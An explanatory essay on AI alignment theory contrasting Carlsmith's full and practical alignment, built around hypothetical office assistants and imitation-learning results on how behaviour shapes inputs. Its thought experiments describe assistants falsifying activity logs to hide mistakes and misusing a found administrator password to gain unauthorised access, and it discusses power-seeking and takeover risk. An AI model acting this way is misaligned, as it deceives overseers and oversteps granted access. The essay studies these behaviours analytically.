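# Alignment on the inputs an AI system actually meets, when its own behaviour helps decide those inputs

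## What does it mean to be aligned on the inputs a system will in fact receive?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their designers intend. A system here is anything that takes in information and responds to it, such as a chatbot that replies to typed messages or an automated office assistant that files emails, answers them or starts a piece of work in response. Nobody can watch a system respond to every message that anyone might send, so whoever calls a system aligned has to decide which messages count. On a strict view, every possible message counts, including those that will never arrive. On a more lenient view, only the messages the system will actually get count, and these depend partly on how the system behaves. For example, an assistant that answers rudely will receive different mail from one that answers politely.

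Joseph Carlsmith named and defined each view in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It examines the argument that advanced AI could permanently take power away from humanity. Carlsmith defines an *input* as information that a system receives through the channels its designers intended, such as a text prompt for the language model GPT-3. Directly changing a model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine how it responds) does not count as giving it an input. He compares the system to a soldier, whose loyalty need not withstand arbitrary brain surgery. He grants that the line will sometimes be hard to draw.

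A system's *policy* is the complete rule for what it does next, given everything it has received and done so far. The rule also covers inputs that the system never receives. For example, an assistant's policy includes what it would do with a forged invoice, even if nobody ever sends it one.

Asker and Doer are two hypothetical office assistants working in identical offices. Each gets 100 requests a week. Eighty are clear, and both assistants carry them out well. The other twenty are ambiguous, such as "tidy up the shared folder". Asker replies to these with a question, while Doer acts at once on its best guess. Training has left both assistants pursuing a clean record instead of the good work their designers wanted, so either one would alter its activity log to hide a mistake if it received a complaint about it. Their policies differ only on ambiguous requests.

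Altering the log is *misaligned behaviour* in Carlsmith's sense, meaning unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Incompetence alone does not count. In his example, designers want a system to make money on the stock market, and it fails because it misjudges whether a price will rise. If it was trying to make money, its behaviour was unintended but not misaligned. By the same test, Doer's behaviour is misaligned when it alters the log, but not when it misreads "tidy up" and deletes the wrong files. Misaligned behaviour is typically competent, which is why Carlsmith likens it to an employee stealing from the company rather than one giving a bad presentation.

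Carlsmith does not claim that the distinction is sharp. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested to him that the trading system is in one sense trying to do something its designers do not want, because given its false belief about the price, they would rather it tried to lose money. Calling the system aligned requires a common-sense reading of the designers' intentions as a whole. Designers may also never have formed any intention about some situations, such as how a robot should react to an asteroid impact. For such cases, Carlsmith suggests asking whether the behaviour would be unwanted. If "misaligned" cannot be given a workable boundary, he is prepared to drop the word and speak only of unintended, or simply catastrophic, behaviour.

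### Full and practical alignment

Carlsmith calls a system *fully aligned* if it does not behave in misaligned ways on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe. These inputs include extremely unlikely ones, such as a nuclear bomb, a ten-kilometre asteroid and a bolt of lightning all hitting the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond, but not, for example, a change in the laws of physics.

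In other respects the standard is more modest than its name suggests. A fully aligned system can still make mistakes, be deceived or even cause a catastrophe, as long as its objectives are not the cause. It also need not share all its designers' values. A cleaning robot that shuts itself down or consults a human whenever it meets something its designers did not plan for could meet the standard without knowing anything about their politics. Carlsmith judges the system with its actual capabilities, not with the unlimited power that some tests of alignment assume. But if some input would improve those capabilities and misaligned behaviour would follow, the system falls short.

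A system is *practically aligned* if it does not engage in misaligned behaviour on any of the inputs it will in fact receive. In a footnote Carlsmith adds that practical alignment holds relative to a set of inputs, and the remark gives a convenient way of putting the definitions side by side. Let S be any set of inputs, and say that a system is aligned relative to S if it shows no misaligned behaviour on any member of S. Let P be the set of all physically possible inputs, and E the set of inputs that the system will encounter. Then:

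- fully aligned = aligned relative to P
- practically aligned = aligned relative to E

Every input the system encounters is physically possible, so E is a subset of P, and full alignment implies practical alignment. The converse doesn't hold, because a system can behave well on every input it encounters and still be disposed to misbehave on a possible input it never encounters. More generally, alignment on a set of inputs implies alignment on every subset, but doesn't guarantee alignment on inputs outside the set.

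The word "any" makes practical alignment stricter than it may sound. One misaligned response in a million is enough to violate it, even if the rest are harmless. Practical alignment also depends on inputs the system has yet to receive, so at release people can only predict E. The same policy may be practically aligned in one workplace and not in another, which is what Carlsmith means when he calls the practical notion "much more flexible and contingent" than the full one.

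Most of Carlsmith's report concerns a narrower sort of misbehaviour, misaligned *power-seeking*. This means active efforts to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend, because of problems with the system's objectives. Examples are hacking into extra computers and resisting shutdown. A system is *fully PS-aligned* if it does none of this on any physically possible input, and *practically PS-aligned* if it does none of it on the inputs it will in fact receive. Suppose a system running an electrical grid has faulty objectives and, during certain storms, sends electricity only to town A when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. This may do serious harm, but it does not threaten humanity's future in the way Carlsmith worries power-seeking could. If the system never engages in misaligned power-seeking, it is practically PS-aligned without being practically aligned.

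### Outer alignment, a definition over the training distribution

Like Carlsmith's definition, one definition of *outer alignment* depends on a limited range of inputs. Outer alignment concerns the objective on which designers train a system. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a system tries out actions, a reward function scores them, and training shifts the system towards whatever scores well. On this definition, outer alignment holds when some aligned policy earns a higher average reward than any unaligned policy on the training distribution, which is the range of situations the system meets in training, each weighted by how often it comes up.

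Outer alignment in this sense is a property of a training set-up, whereas practical alignment is a property of a system in use. Outer alignment also depends on average reward, which a bad response to a very rare situation lowers only slightly. Under Carlsmith's definition, a single such response means the system is not practically aligned.

The definition also contains the word "aligned", so it needs some other account of which inputs an aligned policy must get right. If inputs outside training matter, then for any aligned policy one can describe a twin that behaves identically on every training input but misbehaves on some input that training left out. The two earn the same average reward, so no aligned policy beats every unaligned one, and outer alignment fails however good the reward function is. Critics of the definition have made much the same objection, that it turns any trouble that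 first appears in deployment into a fault of the training objective. One repair is to imagine unlimited data that cover every possible situation, but this brings back a range as wide as P. A looser definition, which requires only that the reward favour good behaviour on the training distribution, is too permissive. A reward function that gives 100 points for walking into lava would satisfy it, so long as the training worlds contained no lava.

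### Where the inputs enter Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith uses his definitions in a six-premise argument about what will happen by 2070. It concerns *APS systems*, which have advanced capabilities, plan in pursuit of objectives, and model accurately enough what gaining power over people would bring about. The first two premises are that building such systems will become feasible and that the incentives to build them will be strong. The last two are that their power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. The inputs come in between:

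- Premise 3: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input they would encounter if deployed than to build ones that would, but that look at least superficially attractive to deploy.
- Premise 4: some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.

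Premise 3 is a hypothetical comparison of systems that designers could build, including many that nobody will ever deploy, with each judged on the inputs it would meet. Premise 4 is a plain prediction about systems in use.

He gives premise 3 a probability of 40% and premise 4, assuming the earlier ones, 65%. The probabilities of all six premises multiply to about 5%, though by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to above 10%. He expects a fully PS-aligned system to be very difficult to build compared with a useful one that isn't fully aligned, but he finds the difficulty of *practical* PS-alignment much harder to think about. He would presumably have given premise 3 more than 40% if it had been about full alignment. That version would also have supported premise 4 less well, because a system does no damage if it never receives the inputs on which it would misbehave. The argument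 works only if both premises use the same notion of alignment.

The later published version makes this easier to miss. Carlsmith cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press). *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) reproduces the premises from the version it cites as Carlsmith 2025, but adds labels and drops the condition that each premise takes the earlier ones for granted. There, premise 3 compares "aligned" with "misaligned" systems, and premise 4 is that some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. Neither mentions inputs. The shorter wording is hardly a change of mind, because the abstract of the 2021 report already used it, and the definition of misaligned behaviour that Thorstad quotes from the 2025 version matches the original.

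Still, the short wording leaves readers to supply the set of inputs. Thorstad, who doubts the argument, simplifies by treating a system as misaligned if its goals are undesirable. He points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea would then count as misaligned, and that such mild misalignment cannot support the argument's conclusion about human disempowerment. The longer wording of premise 3 avoids this problem because its test is whether the system would seek power on inputs it would encounter, and overvaluing green tea may never lead to that. It does not resolve Thorstad's larger doubt about whether developers are likely to deploy systems with objectives bad enough to disempower humanity.

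### The red flag and the two tasks

Carlsmith thinks people ultimately care about practical alignment, but that full alignment still matters. If a system's objectives would lead it to harm its builders or seize power over them in some physically possible circumstances, he considers that "at the least, a red flag about your project", even if those circumstances never arise. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who argues that builders should want a system that never searches for ways to kill them, and should not settle for one that searches and finds none.

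With full alignment, builders also don't have to predict or control the system's inputs. How much this matters depends on the stakes. Bridges don't need to survive a nuclear attack, but Carlsmith thinks a facility storing a virus that could kill nearly everyone should. He considers such a virus a better analogy for power-seeking AI than a bridge or a plane.

Between full alignment and mere luck there is room for a mixed strategy, and he divides the work of practical PS-alignment into two tasks:

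1. Designers shape the system's objectives so that, on every input in some set X, those objectives never lead it into misaligned power-seeking.
2. Designers and other decision-makers restrict the inputs that the system receives to X.

In the notation above, the first task is to make the system PS-aligned relative to X, and the second is to keep E inside X. Success at both yields practical PS-alignment. The larger X is, the less the system's inputs need to be restricted, and a fully PS-aligned system needs no input restrictions.

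The first task is harder than good test results suggest. Carlsmith borrows the example of a system that learns to leave mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. The system may have learned to look for green arrows rather than exits. In familiar mazes it would behave the same way in either case, but if the arrow were somewhere else, a system that had learned to look for arrows would go to the arrow. For the second task, designers can limit what a system is able to do, for instance by denying it internet access, or change its incentives. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor who cares only about his own money. The employer pays him for the work and keeps the company bank account out of his reach.

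The same two tasks apply to ordinary misaligned behaviour like Doer's. Doer's designers could retrain it so that complaints no longer lead it to tamper with the log. Or the office could send every complaint to a human manager. Doer would then keep its defect but never receive the input that triggers it.

On this picture, people restrict a system's inputs from outside, but Carlsmith also observes that designers will struggle to keep deployment inputs close to the training distribution, partly because the world changes and a system's own actions can change it. Suppose that people in the two offices complain only about work done wrongly, and that Doer guesses wrong on half of its ambiguous requests. Doer then receives ten complaints a week and falsifies its log, while Asker, which checks first, receives none. Neither assistant is fully aligned, and both would respond to a complaint in the same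 way, but by Carlsmith's definition Asker is practically aligned and Doer is not. Although the offices are identical, "the inputs it will in fact receive" differ between Asker and Doer. This leaves open whose inputs we should use to judge a system that helps determine them.

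## How does a system's own behaviour decide what it meets next?

Asker and Doer received different mail in identical offices because each assistant's replies affected what came back to it. The process is a loop between a system and its *environment*, which means everything outside the policy that decides which input comes next: users, software, overseers and other AI systems. One pass through the loop looks like this:

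1. An input arrives, such as "tidy up the shared folder".
2. The policy produces an output, such as a question to a colleague or a command to a program.
3. The environment replies. The colleague answers, or the program returns a list of files.
4. The reply is the next input, and the loop begins again with a longer history behind it.

Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, wrote the loop down as a product of probabilities. Let π stand for the policy, μ for the environment, x for inputs and y for outputs. Leaving out the rewards in their version, and starting with an input where they start with an action, the probability of a particular history is:

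μ(x₁) × π(y₁ | x₁) × μ(x₂ | x₁, y₁) × π(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂) × …

The upright bar means "given". The factors alternate between the environment and the policy, and every environment factor after the first depends on what the system has already done. Adding up the probabilities of all the histories in which an input appears at a particular step gives the probability of meeting that input at that step. These probabilities make up the *induced input distribution* of a given policy in a given environment. It is defined only for a particular pairing of the two, such as Asker and the office it works in.

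### A fixed stream of mail and a chain of tool calls

When a spam filter sorts a fixed stream of email, its verdict on one message has no effect on which message comes next. The outputs therefore drop out of the environment's factors, and μ(x₂ | x₁, y₁) becomes μ(x₂ | x₁). Two filters that disagree about every message still receive the same messages, so running a new filter on last month's mail shows how it would have done then. Ryabko and Hutter call this case passive sequence prediction and describe it as comparably easy. Real mail only approximates it, because a filter's verdicts affect its later inputs once spammers reword what it blocks.

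An AI agent, a system that acts by calling software tools, creates much of its own input. In the coding agent Codex, as InfoQ (2026) describes it, the language model can respond with a request to run a tool. The agent runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and passes the longer prompt back to the model, repeating this until the model produces a closing message for the user. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The user may have typed only one sentence, and almost everything else the model reads in that turn results from its own actions. Inputs recorded from one agent last month would therefore be a poor test of a different agent, since most of them would be results of tool calls the new agent hadn't made.

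### Through its own earlier outputs

A language model affects its own inputs even without tools, because it writes a small piece of text at a time and each piece depends on the ones before it. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) defines the model's situation at each step as the original problem plus everything the model has written so far. If a model gets a date wrong in its second sentence, the wrong date is part of its input for the rest of the answer. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) describes how a departure from the training text changes the input to every later prediction, so the gap between training and use can widen as the text gets longer.

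Whether a model's own text counts as an input in Carlsmith's sense depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the model, its earlier text is an input, because it comes back through the prompt, which is an intended channel. If the system is the whole assistant, that text never leaves it, and only messages and tool results are inputs. The choice makes little difference to the loop between behaviour and later inputs, because a policy takes account of the system's past outputs either way.

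A learner that acts affects what it observes next, which breaks the usual assumption in statistical learning theory that examples come independently from one fixed source. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how quickly mistakes can add up as a result when a learner copies an expert, for instance at steering a car in a racing game. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert gets into. After one mistake the car may be half off the track, where the expert never drove and the learner has nothing to copy. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can then reach the order of T²ε, compared with Tε if the learner stayed in situations the expert gets into. With ε at 1 in 1,000 and T at 100, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1.

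That is an upper limit, though some problems do show the same quadratic growth. In an example that Ross and colleagues take from Kääriäinen, a learner practises predicting each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use must predict from its own previous answer. Their formula for this example gives about 4.7 mistakes for the same ε and T. Ross and colleagues also show that the extra cost grows only in proportion to T if the learner's error rate is ε in the situations its own behaviour leads to, and the expert could recover from any of its mistakes within a few steps.

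### Through other people's choices

Users decide what to send a system and how much to leave to it, and they may base those decisions partly on how it has behaved. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that among people with fewer than 50 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, roughly 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without the user approving each step. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving every action to stepping in when something went wrong.

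Anthropic interprets the figures as showing a gradual build-up of trust, which would be one way an agent's behaviour affects its later inputs, but the data don't separate this effect from other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the rise may come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who disliked the agent's work may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. A company can also change how much an agent does unsupervised without any change in users' trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced such a change for several subscription plans, so the earlier figures describe habits under an older default.

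The same data contain a real counterpart to Asker. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so 13% of the time to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 12% of the time to request missing credentials or access. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments, and Claude itself made the classifications. Still, the company says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. So a developer's choice about how often an agent asks questions also affects whether the agent's next input is a user's answer or the result of its own action.

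Some of these effects are hard to reverse. A client who leaves after one rude reply sends no more mail, even if the assistant becomes polite. Ryabko and Hutter call such features of an environment *traps*, and their results cover only environments where a system can still achieve the best possible long-run reward after any finite run of bad actions.

An environment can also respond to a system's policy, for instance when someone examines what the system would do before deciding what to send it. This raises separate problems because the input then depends on more than the system's past actions.

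The loop is one of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting that designers can keep deployment inputs close to the training distribution. This matters because he expects practical PS-alignment to be easier the more deployment resembles the conditions in which people have already seen the system behave well. He adds that a system may have more influence after deployment than it had in training, which is already a change in distribution and one that a sophisticated enough system might notice. For example, an assistant's emails might go to simulated colleagues in a test but to real people who act on them in an office. A year before his report, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) named the changes in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes, as when a news recommender's choices drive some readers away.

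### Asker and Doer in a single episode

To calculate anything about Asker and Doer, we need a tighter set-up than a week of office mail. From here on, a stray password replaces the complaints and the altered log. An *episode* is one job, from the first input until the assistant has finished, and it follows these rules:

- The first input is a routine request with probability 0.9 and an ambiguous request with probability 0.1.
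- If the request is routine, the assistant carries it out and the episode ends.
- If the request is ambiguous, the assistant either asks the user what they meant or proceeds on its own reading. The designers are happy with either.
- If it asks, the user answers, the assistant does the job and the episode ends.
- If it proceeds, it opens some files. Half the time one of them contains an administrator password that somebody left there by mistake.
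- An assistant that sees the password either ignores it or misuses it, by giving itself access that the office never granted.

A password that arrives in a tool result counts as an input, even if nobody meant to send it, because the designers intended the assistant to receive tool results. If the assistant misuses the password, that counts as misaligned behaviour because the misuse comes from a problem with its objectives.

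Asker always asks, but it would misuse the password every time it saw one. Doer always proceeds, and it misuses the password 2% of the time. The chance that an assistant sees the password is the chance of an ambiguous request, times the chance that the assistant proceeds, times the chance that the password is in the files. Multiplying by the chance of misuse gives the rate of misaligned behaviour:

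- Asker sees the password in 0.1 × 0 × 0.5 = 0 episodes, and so misuses it in 0 × 1 = 0.
- Doer sees the password in 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of episodes, or 1 in 20, and misuses it in 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

The 0.1 and the 0.5 describe the office and are the same for both assistants. This is a simplification, since users might start sending a quick assistant more of their ambiguous requests. If the ambiguous share of Doer's requests rose to 0.2, Doer would see the password in 1 episode in 10 and misuse it in 1 in 500, with no change in its policy.

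These are probabilities, whereas Carlsmith's definition concerns the inputs a system will in fact receive. Over 1,000 episodes, Doer has about a 37% chance of never misusing the password, in which case it would turn out to have been practically aligned for that period. Asker is certain never to misuse it, because in this office its chance of seeing the password is zero.

### Counting visits

An episode can contain more than one input, and reinforcement learning counts them with the *occupancy measure*. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) defines this as the expected discounted number of times that a policy visits a situation and takes a given action there. "Discounted" means that a visit at step t, counting from zero, has weight γᵗ, where γ is a number from 0 to 1. If γ is below 1, later visits count for less. If γ is 1, the measure is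 the average number of visits per episode. Some papers rescale the measure into a probability distribution, as *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) does by multiplying it by 1 − γ.

With γ equal to 1, the two assistants' inputs per episode are:

| Input | Asker | Doer |
|---|---|---|
| Routine request | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ambiguous request | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| User's answer to a question | 0.1 | 0 |
| Files without the password | 0 | 0.05 |
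| Files with the password | 0 | 0.05 |

Each column adds up to 1.1 because one episode in ten has a second input. If γ were 0.9, the password would have a weight of 0.045 for Doer, because it can only arrive at the second step, and its weight for Asker would still be zero.

An average can leave out the order of events. Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that repeats an action a fixed number of times and then stops. Suppose one assistant sends a colleague exactly one reminder per episode, while another flips a fair coin before each possible reminder and stops at the first tails. Both send one reminder per episode on average, but the coin-flipping assistant sends ten or more in about 1 episode in 1,000. If the colleague's patience matters, the description of the situation has to include how many reminders the assistant has already sent. For language models, the usual description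 includes the whole text so far, so it keeps this information.

Laroche and colleagues also require a policy to forget everything between episodes, because otherwise its visit counts could differ from one episode to the next. The figures for Asker and Doer depend on this assumption. If an assistant remembered earlier jobs, or its users' trust built up over many jobs, one would have to treat the whole deployment as a single long episode.

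Usually nobody knows the environment well enough to fill in such a table beforehand. Ross and colleagues point out that the only option then is to run the policy and sample the distribution. For a 95% chance of seeing Doer find the password at least once, we would need to run 59 episodes. For the same chance of seeing it misuse a password, we would need about 3,000. No number of episodes with Asker in this office would show what Asker does with a password.

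For many purposes in reinforcement learning, this doesn't matter. A policy's average reward depends only on its occupancy measure, and Laroche and colleagues call it "unimportant" to specify what a policy does in situations with zero occupancy, since the policy will almost surely never reach them. A twin of Asker that also always asks, but would ignore the password if it saw one, has the same occupancy measure as Asker in this office and earns the same reward, whatever the reward function.

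Suppose the users are tired of questions, and the designers adjust Asker to proceed on ambiguous requests. They change nothing else, and proceeding is acceptable in itself. Asker now sees the password in 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of its episodes and misuses it every time. Its rate of misaligned behaviour rises from zero to 1 episode in 20, which is fifty times Doer's. The same adjustment leaves the twin's rate at zero, although nobody could have told the twin from Asker by any record of their earlier work in the office.

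## Is the definition circular?

The definition of practical alignment can look circular. Whether a system is practically aligned depends on the inputs it will receive, and those inputs depend on its behaviour, which is what we are trying to judge. If the definition were really circular, calling Asker practically aligned would be empty, because we would need the verdict before we could find the inputs on which to base it.

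It isn't a circle, because "how the system behaves" means something different at each end. The inputs depend on what the system does. The verdict depends on whether anything it did was misaligned, and we can work out the inputs without asking that. In Ryabko and Hutter's formula, a policy and an environment together generate a sequence of inputs and outputs, and no term in the formula refers to alignment. Here is one episode with Doer:

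1. The office sends the first input. Nothing Doer has done affects it. Suppose it is the ambiguous request to tidy up the shared folder.
2. Doer's policy determines the response, which is to open some files.
3. The environment determines what the files contain. Suppose one holds the administrator password.
4. Doer's policy determines the next response. Doer either ignores the password or, 2% of the time, misuses it.
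5. The episode ends, and the list of inputs is complete. Only now does anyone have to ask whether a response was misaligned.

The definition is not circular, because each step, including its random draws, depends only on earlier steps. Similarly, a chess player's moves help determine which positions she faces, but it is not circular to say that she got through a game without a blunder.

The argument also needs a meaning for "misaligned behaviour" that doesn't depend on practical alignment. Carlsmith's definition provides one, because it refers to the designers' intentions and the system's objectives but not to any set of inputs. To attribute a particular act to Doer's objectives, we might have to consider what Doer would do in other situations, such as whether it would take a password it had no use for. That requires knowing more of Doer's policy, but not whether Doer is practically aligned.

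### Does the order ever fail?

A system that learns on the job does not make the definition circular, because its policy can include a rule for learning, as long as that rule is fixed in advance. Other AI systems in the office, including copies of the same assistant, don't make it circular either, because each message they send is an event that depends on earlier events.

The assumptions that the policy is fixed and that each input depends only on earlier events matter more. The first fails if people keep retraining the system on the inputs it meets, and we then have to ask whether the process stabilizes. The second may fail if someone in the environment responds to what the system *would* do. Later sections cover both cases.

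A harder case for the definition is an environment that responds to the verdict. Suppose an office gives access to its shared files only to assistants that an auditor has certified as practically aligned. The auditor is assessing an assistant that always proceeds and would misuse any password it saw. If the auditor certifies it, it will eventually open a file containing a password, and the certificate will be wrong. If the auditor refuses, the assistant never sees a password, and it would have deserved the certificate. The definition still gives a clear answer in each case, but the auditor can't announce the right answer in advance, because the announcement changes which answer is right.

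### A sound definition that is hard to aim at

Ross and colleagues point out that training a policy to do well on its own inputs is a difficult optimisation problem, even when training it on a fixed set of inputs would be easy. Changing the policy changes both its responses and the inputs it must do well on.

The office example shows why. Let p be the probability that an assistant proceeds on an ambiguous request and m the probability that it misuses a password it sees. Its rate of misaligned behaviour is 0.1 × p × 0.5 × m, or 0.05pm. Asker, with p = 0 and m = 1, has a rate of zero, and so does an assistant with p = 1 and m = 0. An assistant halfway between them, with both probabilities at 0.5, has a rate of 0.0125, or 1 episode in 80. Gradually changing both probabilities together to turn Asker into the second assistant would therefore produce worse assistants along the way. If the inputs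 were fixed and contained the password 5% of the time, the rate would be 0.05m, and every reduction in m would be an improvement.

### Choosing the inputs first

Designers usually work in the other order. They choose a set of inputs X and then take on Carlsmith's two tasks, which are to make the system behave well on X and to keep its inputs inside X. This does create a self-consistency condition, because the finished system's own actions must not lead it to inputs outside X.

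Call X *closed* for a policy in an environment if, whenever every input so far has belonged to X, the policy's response either ends the episode or brings back another input from X. Now suppose that:

- the first input always belongs to X;
- X is closed for the policy in that environment;
- the policy never responds to an input from X in a misaligned way, whatever inputs from X came before it.

Then the policy is practically aligned in that environment. The proof is by induction. The first input belongs to X, and if the first n inputs belong to X, closure guarantees that the next one does too. So every input the system encounters is in X, and the system behaves well on all of them.

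The designers need only a set X large enough to contain every input the system will meet, not the exact list of those inputs. They can check closure one step at a time, by asking where the system's response to each situation in X could lead.

Take X to be {routine request, ambiguous request}. Asker's questions bring back answers from users, which need a place in the scheme. Since an answer tells the assistant what to do, count it as a routine request. Then X is closed for Asker. It isn't closed for Doer, which opens files whenever a request is ambiguous and so leaves X in 1 episode in 10. Adding files to the set gives the following:

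| Set X | Closed for Asker? | Closed for Doer? | Do both behave well on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and ambiguous requests | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, plus files without the password | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, plus files with the password | Yes | Yes | No |

The proof applies to Asker with either of the smaller sets. It never applies to Doer, because any closed set that contains Doer's first inputs must also contain the password, which Doer sometimes misuses. If the office removed passwords from its shared files, the middle set would become closed for Doer too, without any change to Doer.

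Both assistants would pass a test that used only the two kinds of request, since the designers are happy with asking and with proceeding. The assistants differ in the later inputs that their acceptable answers lead to. The designers can't check those inputs until they have a finished policy, and if they then enlarge X and retrain, the new policy may lead to different inputs.

### Closure is cheap

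Under the rules of the episode, an assistant that ignores every request and opens no files only ever meets inputs in {routine request, ambiguous request}, and it is practically aligned but useless. In a real office, people would send it reminders and complaints, so X would have to include those, but an assistant that ignored them too would still never misbehave.

At the other extreme, the set of all physically possible inputs is automatically closed for every policy, because no possible input lies outside it, but the designers then have to achieve full alignment. The condition matters only between these extremes, for a system that does useful work and that its designers have made safe on a limited set of inputs. Carlsmith's argument is about such systems. He thinks that many of the tasks people want AI to do call for planning and an understanding of the wider situation. Leaving those tasks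 undone would reduce the risk, in his view, but would also substantially limit how useful AI can be.

### Sets that are only nearly closed

Useful systems make mistakes, so exact closure is a demanding requirement. Suppose Asker mistakenly proceeds on 1 ambiguous request in 100. It then leaves the set {routine request, ambiguous request} in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of its episodes. Over 100 episodes, the chance that it leaves at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. In half of the episodes where it leaves, it finds the password, which it always misuses, so its behaviour is misaligned in 1 episode in 2,000.

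In this example the slips don't build on one another, because each episode starts afresh. They can build up within one long job, as *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed for systems that learn by copying an expert.

Suppose a learner doing a coding job of T = 100 steps has an error rate of ε = 0.001 in the situations its expert gets into. After its first mistake, such as editing the wrong file, every later step is also wrong. The chance that it has gone wrong by a given step is about 1% at step 10, 4.9% at step 50 and 9.5% at step 100. Adding up these chances for every step gives an average of 4.9 wrong steps. If mistakes didn't cause further mistakes, the average would be 0.1. For a job of 200 steps the average is 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

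For the 100-step job, the theoretical maximum, T²ε, is 10 wrong steps. A learner reaches it when all its original mistakes come at the start. If it goes wrong at step one with probability 0.1, and would never go wrong later in the expert's situations, its average error rate over the expert's 100 steps is still 0.001. But one time in ten it gets the whole job wrong, so it averages 0.1 × 100 = 10 wrong steps.

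These are mistakes, and most mistakes aren't misaligned behaviour. They matter for alignment because a mistake can take a system outside X, where nobody has made it safe. A practically aligned system behaves well everywhere in X, so its chance of ever misbehaving is no greater than its chance of ever leaving X, which is at most T times the chance of leaving at each step. That bound grows in proportion to the length of the job, but the amount of misaligned behaviour can grow with the square of the length, since a system that has left X may misbehave at every step from then on.

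### Training on the learner's own situations

The time order that makes the definition sound also suggests a way of training. In *forward training*, which Ross and Bagnell introduced, a separate policy handles each step. The trainers teach the first policy on the first inputs, which don't depend on anything the learner does. They run it to find out what the second inputs look like, train the second policy on those, and continue, so every policy trains on the inputs it will actually receive. But a 100-step task needs 100 policies, trained one after another.

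DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is Ross and colleagues' more practical version, with a single policy:

1. The expert does the task. The trainers record each situation along with what the expert did, and train a policy to copy it.
2. They run this policy and record the situations *it* gets into.
3. The expert indicates what it would have done in each of those situations.
4. The trainers add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.
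5. After many rounds, they keep the policy that does best in validation.

The trainers add to X the inputs that the learner's own behaviour brings about, rather than fixing X at the outset. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough runs in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies does nearly as well in its own situations as the best single policy could have done on everything collected. Its expected number of mistakes is about Tε plus a constant, where ε is now that best policy's error rate on the collected data. For other measures of loss, Tε is multiplied by u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. If a wrong action ruins the rest of the job, u can be as large as T, and the total can again grow with the square of T.

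The proof assumes a strongly convex training loss, roughly a bowl shape with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have. Also, ε may be larger than before, since one policy now has to handle the situations the learner gets into as well as the expert's. A more serious problem for safety is that the trainers must let an imperfect learner get into trouble to collect examples of it. That is harmless in a racing game, but to show Doer what to do with a stray password, its trainers would have to let it find one, preferably a fake one in a simulated office.

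The idea is still used for AI agents. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) train small models to carry out tasks in a web browser by learning from a larger one. The small model first copies the large model's successful runs. It then attempts the tasks itself, and the large model finds the first wrong step in each failed attempt and rewrites the rest. Ishmam and Marino argue that correcting only the actions, as DAgger does, isn't enough for such agents. An agent's written plans and notes become part of its later inputs, so correcting a click but not the faulty plan behind it leaves the source of the mistake in place.

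Their method succeeded on 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points more tasks than the alternatives they tried, including plain copying and other ways of using the large model's corrections. Since the method also rewrites corrections in the small model's own style and changes how training weights them, it's unclear how much of the gain came from training on the small model's own situations. The gain is also in task success, and a more successful agent isn't necessarily better aligned.

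### Results that narrow the bound

Later work has shown that copying recorded behaviour needn't be as costly as the T² bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied training with the *logarithmic loss*. Instead of counting wrong actions, this loss penalises a learner according to how little probability it gave to the action the expert took. Language models learn to predict text in the same way. Foster and colleagues showed that the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to T under three conditions:

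- The learner is capable of representing the expert's policy exactly.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do.

If the total reward for a job has a fixed cap, however long the job is, the number needn't grow with T at all.

Foster and colleagues' proof relies on the probability that the learner and the expert differ at least once over a whole run. Until they first differ, they have done the same things and so face the same inputs. The probability is therefore the same whether we measure it on the expert's runs or the learner's, and the usual penalty for moving from one set of inputs to the other disappears.

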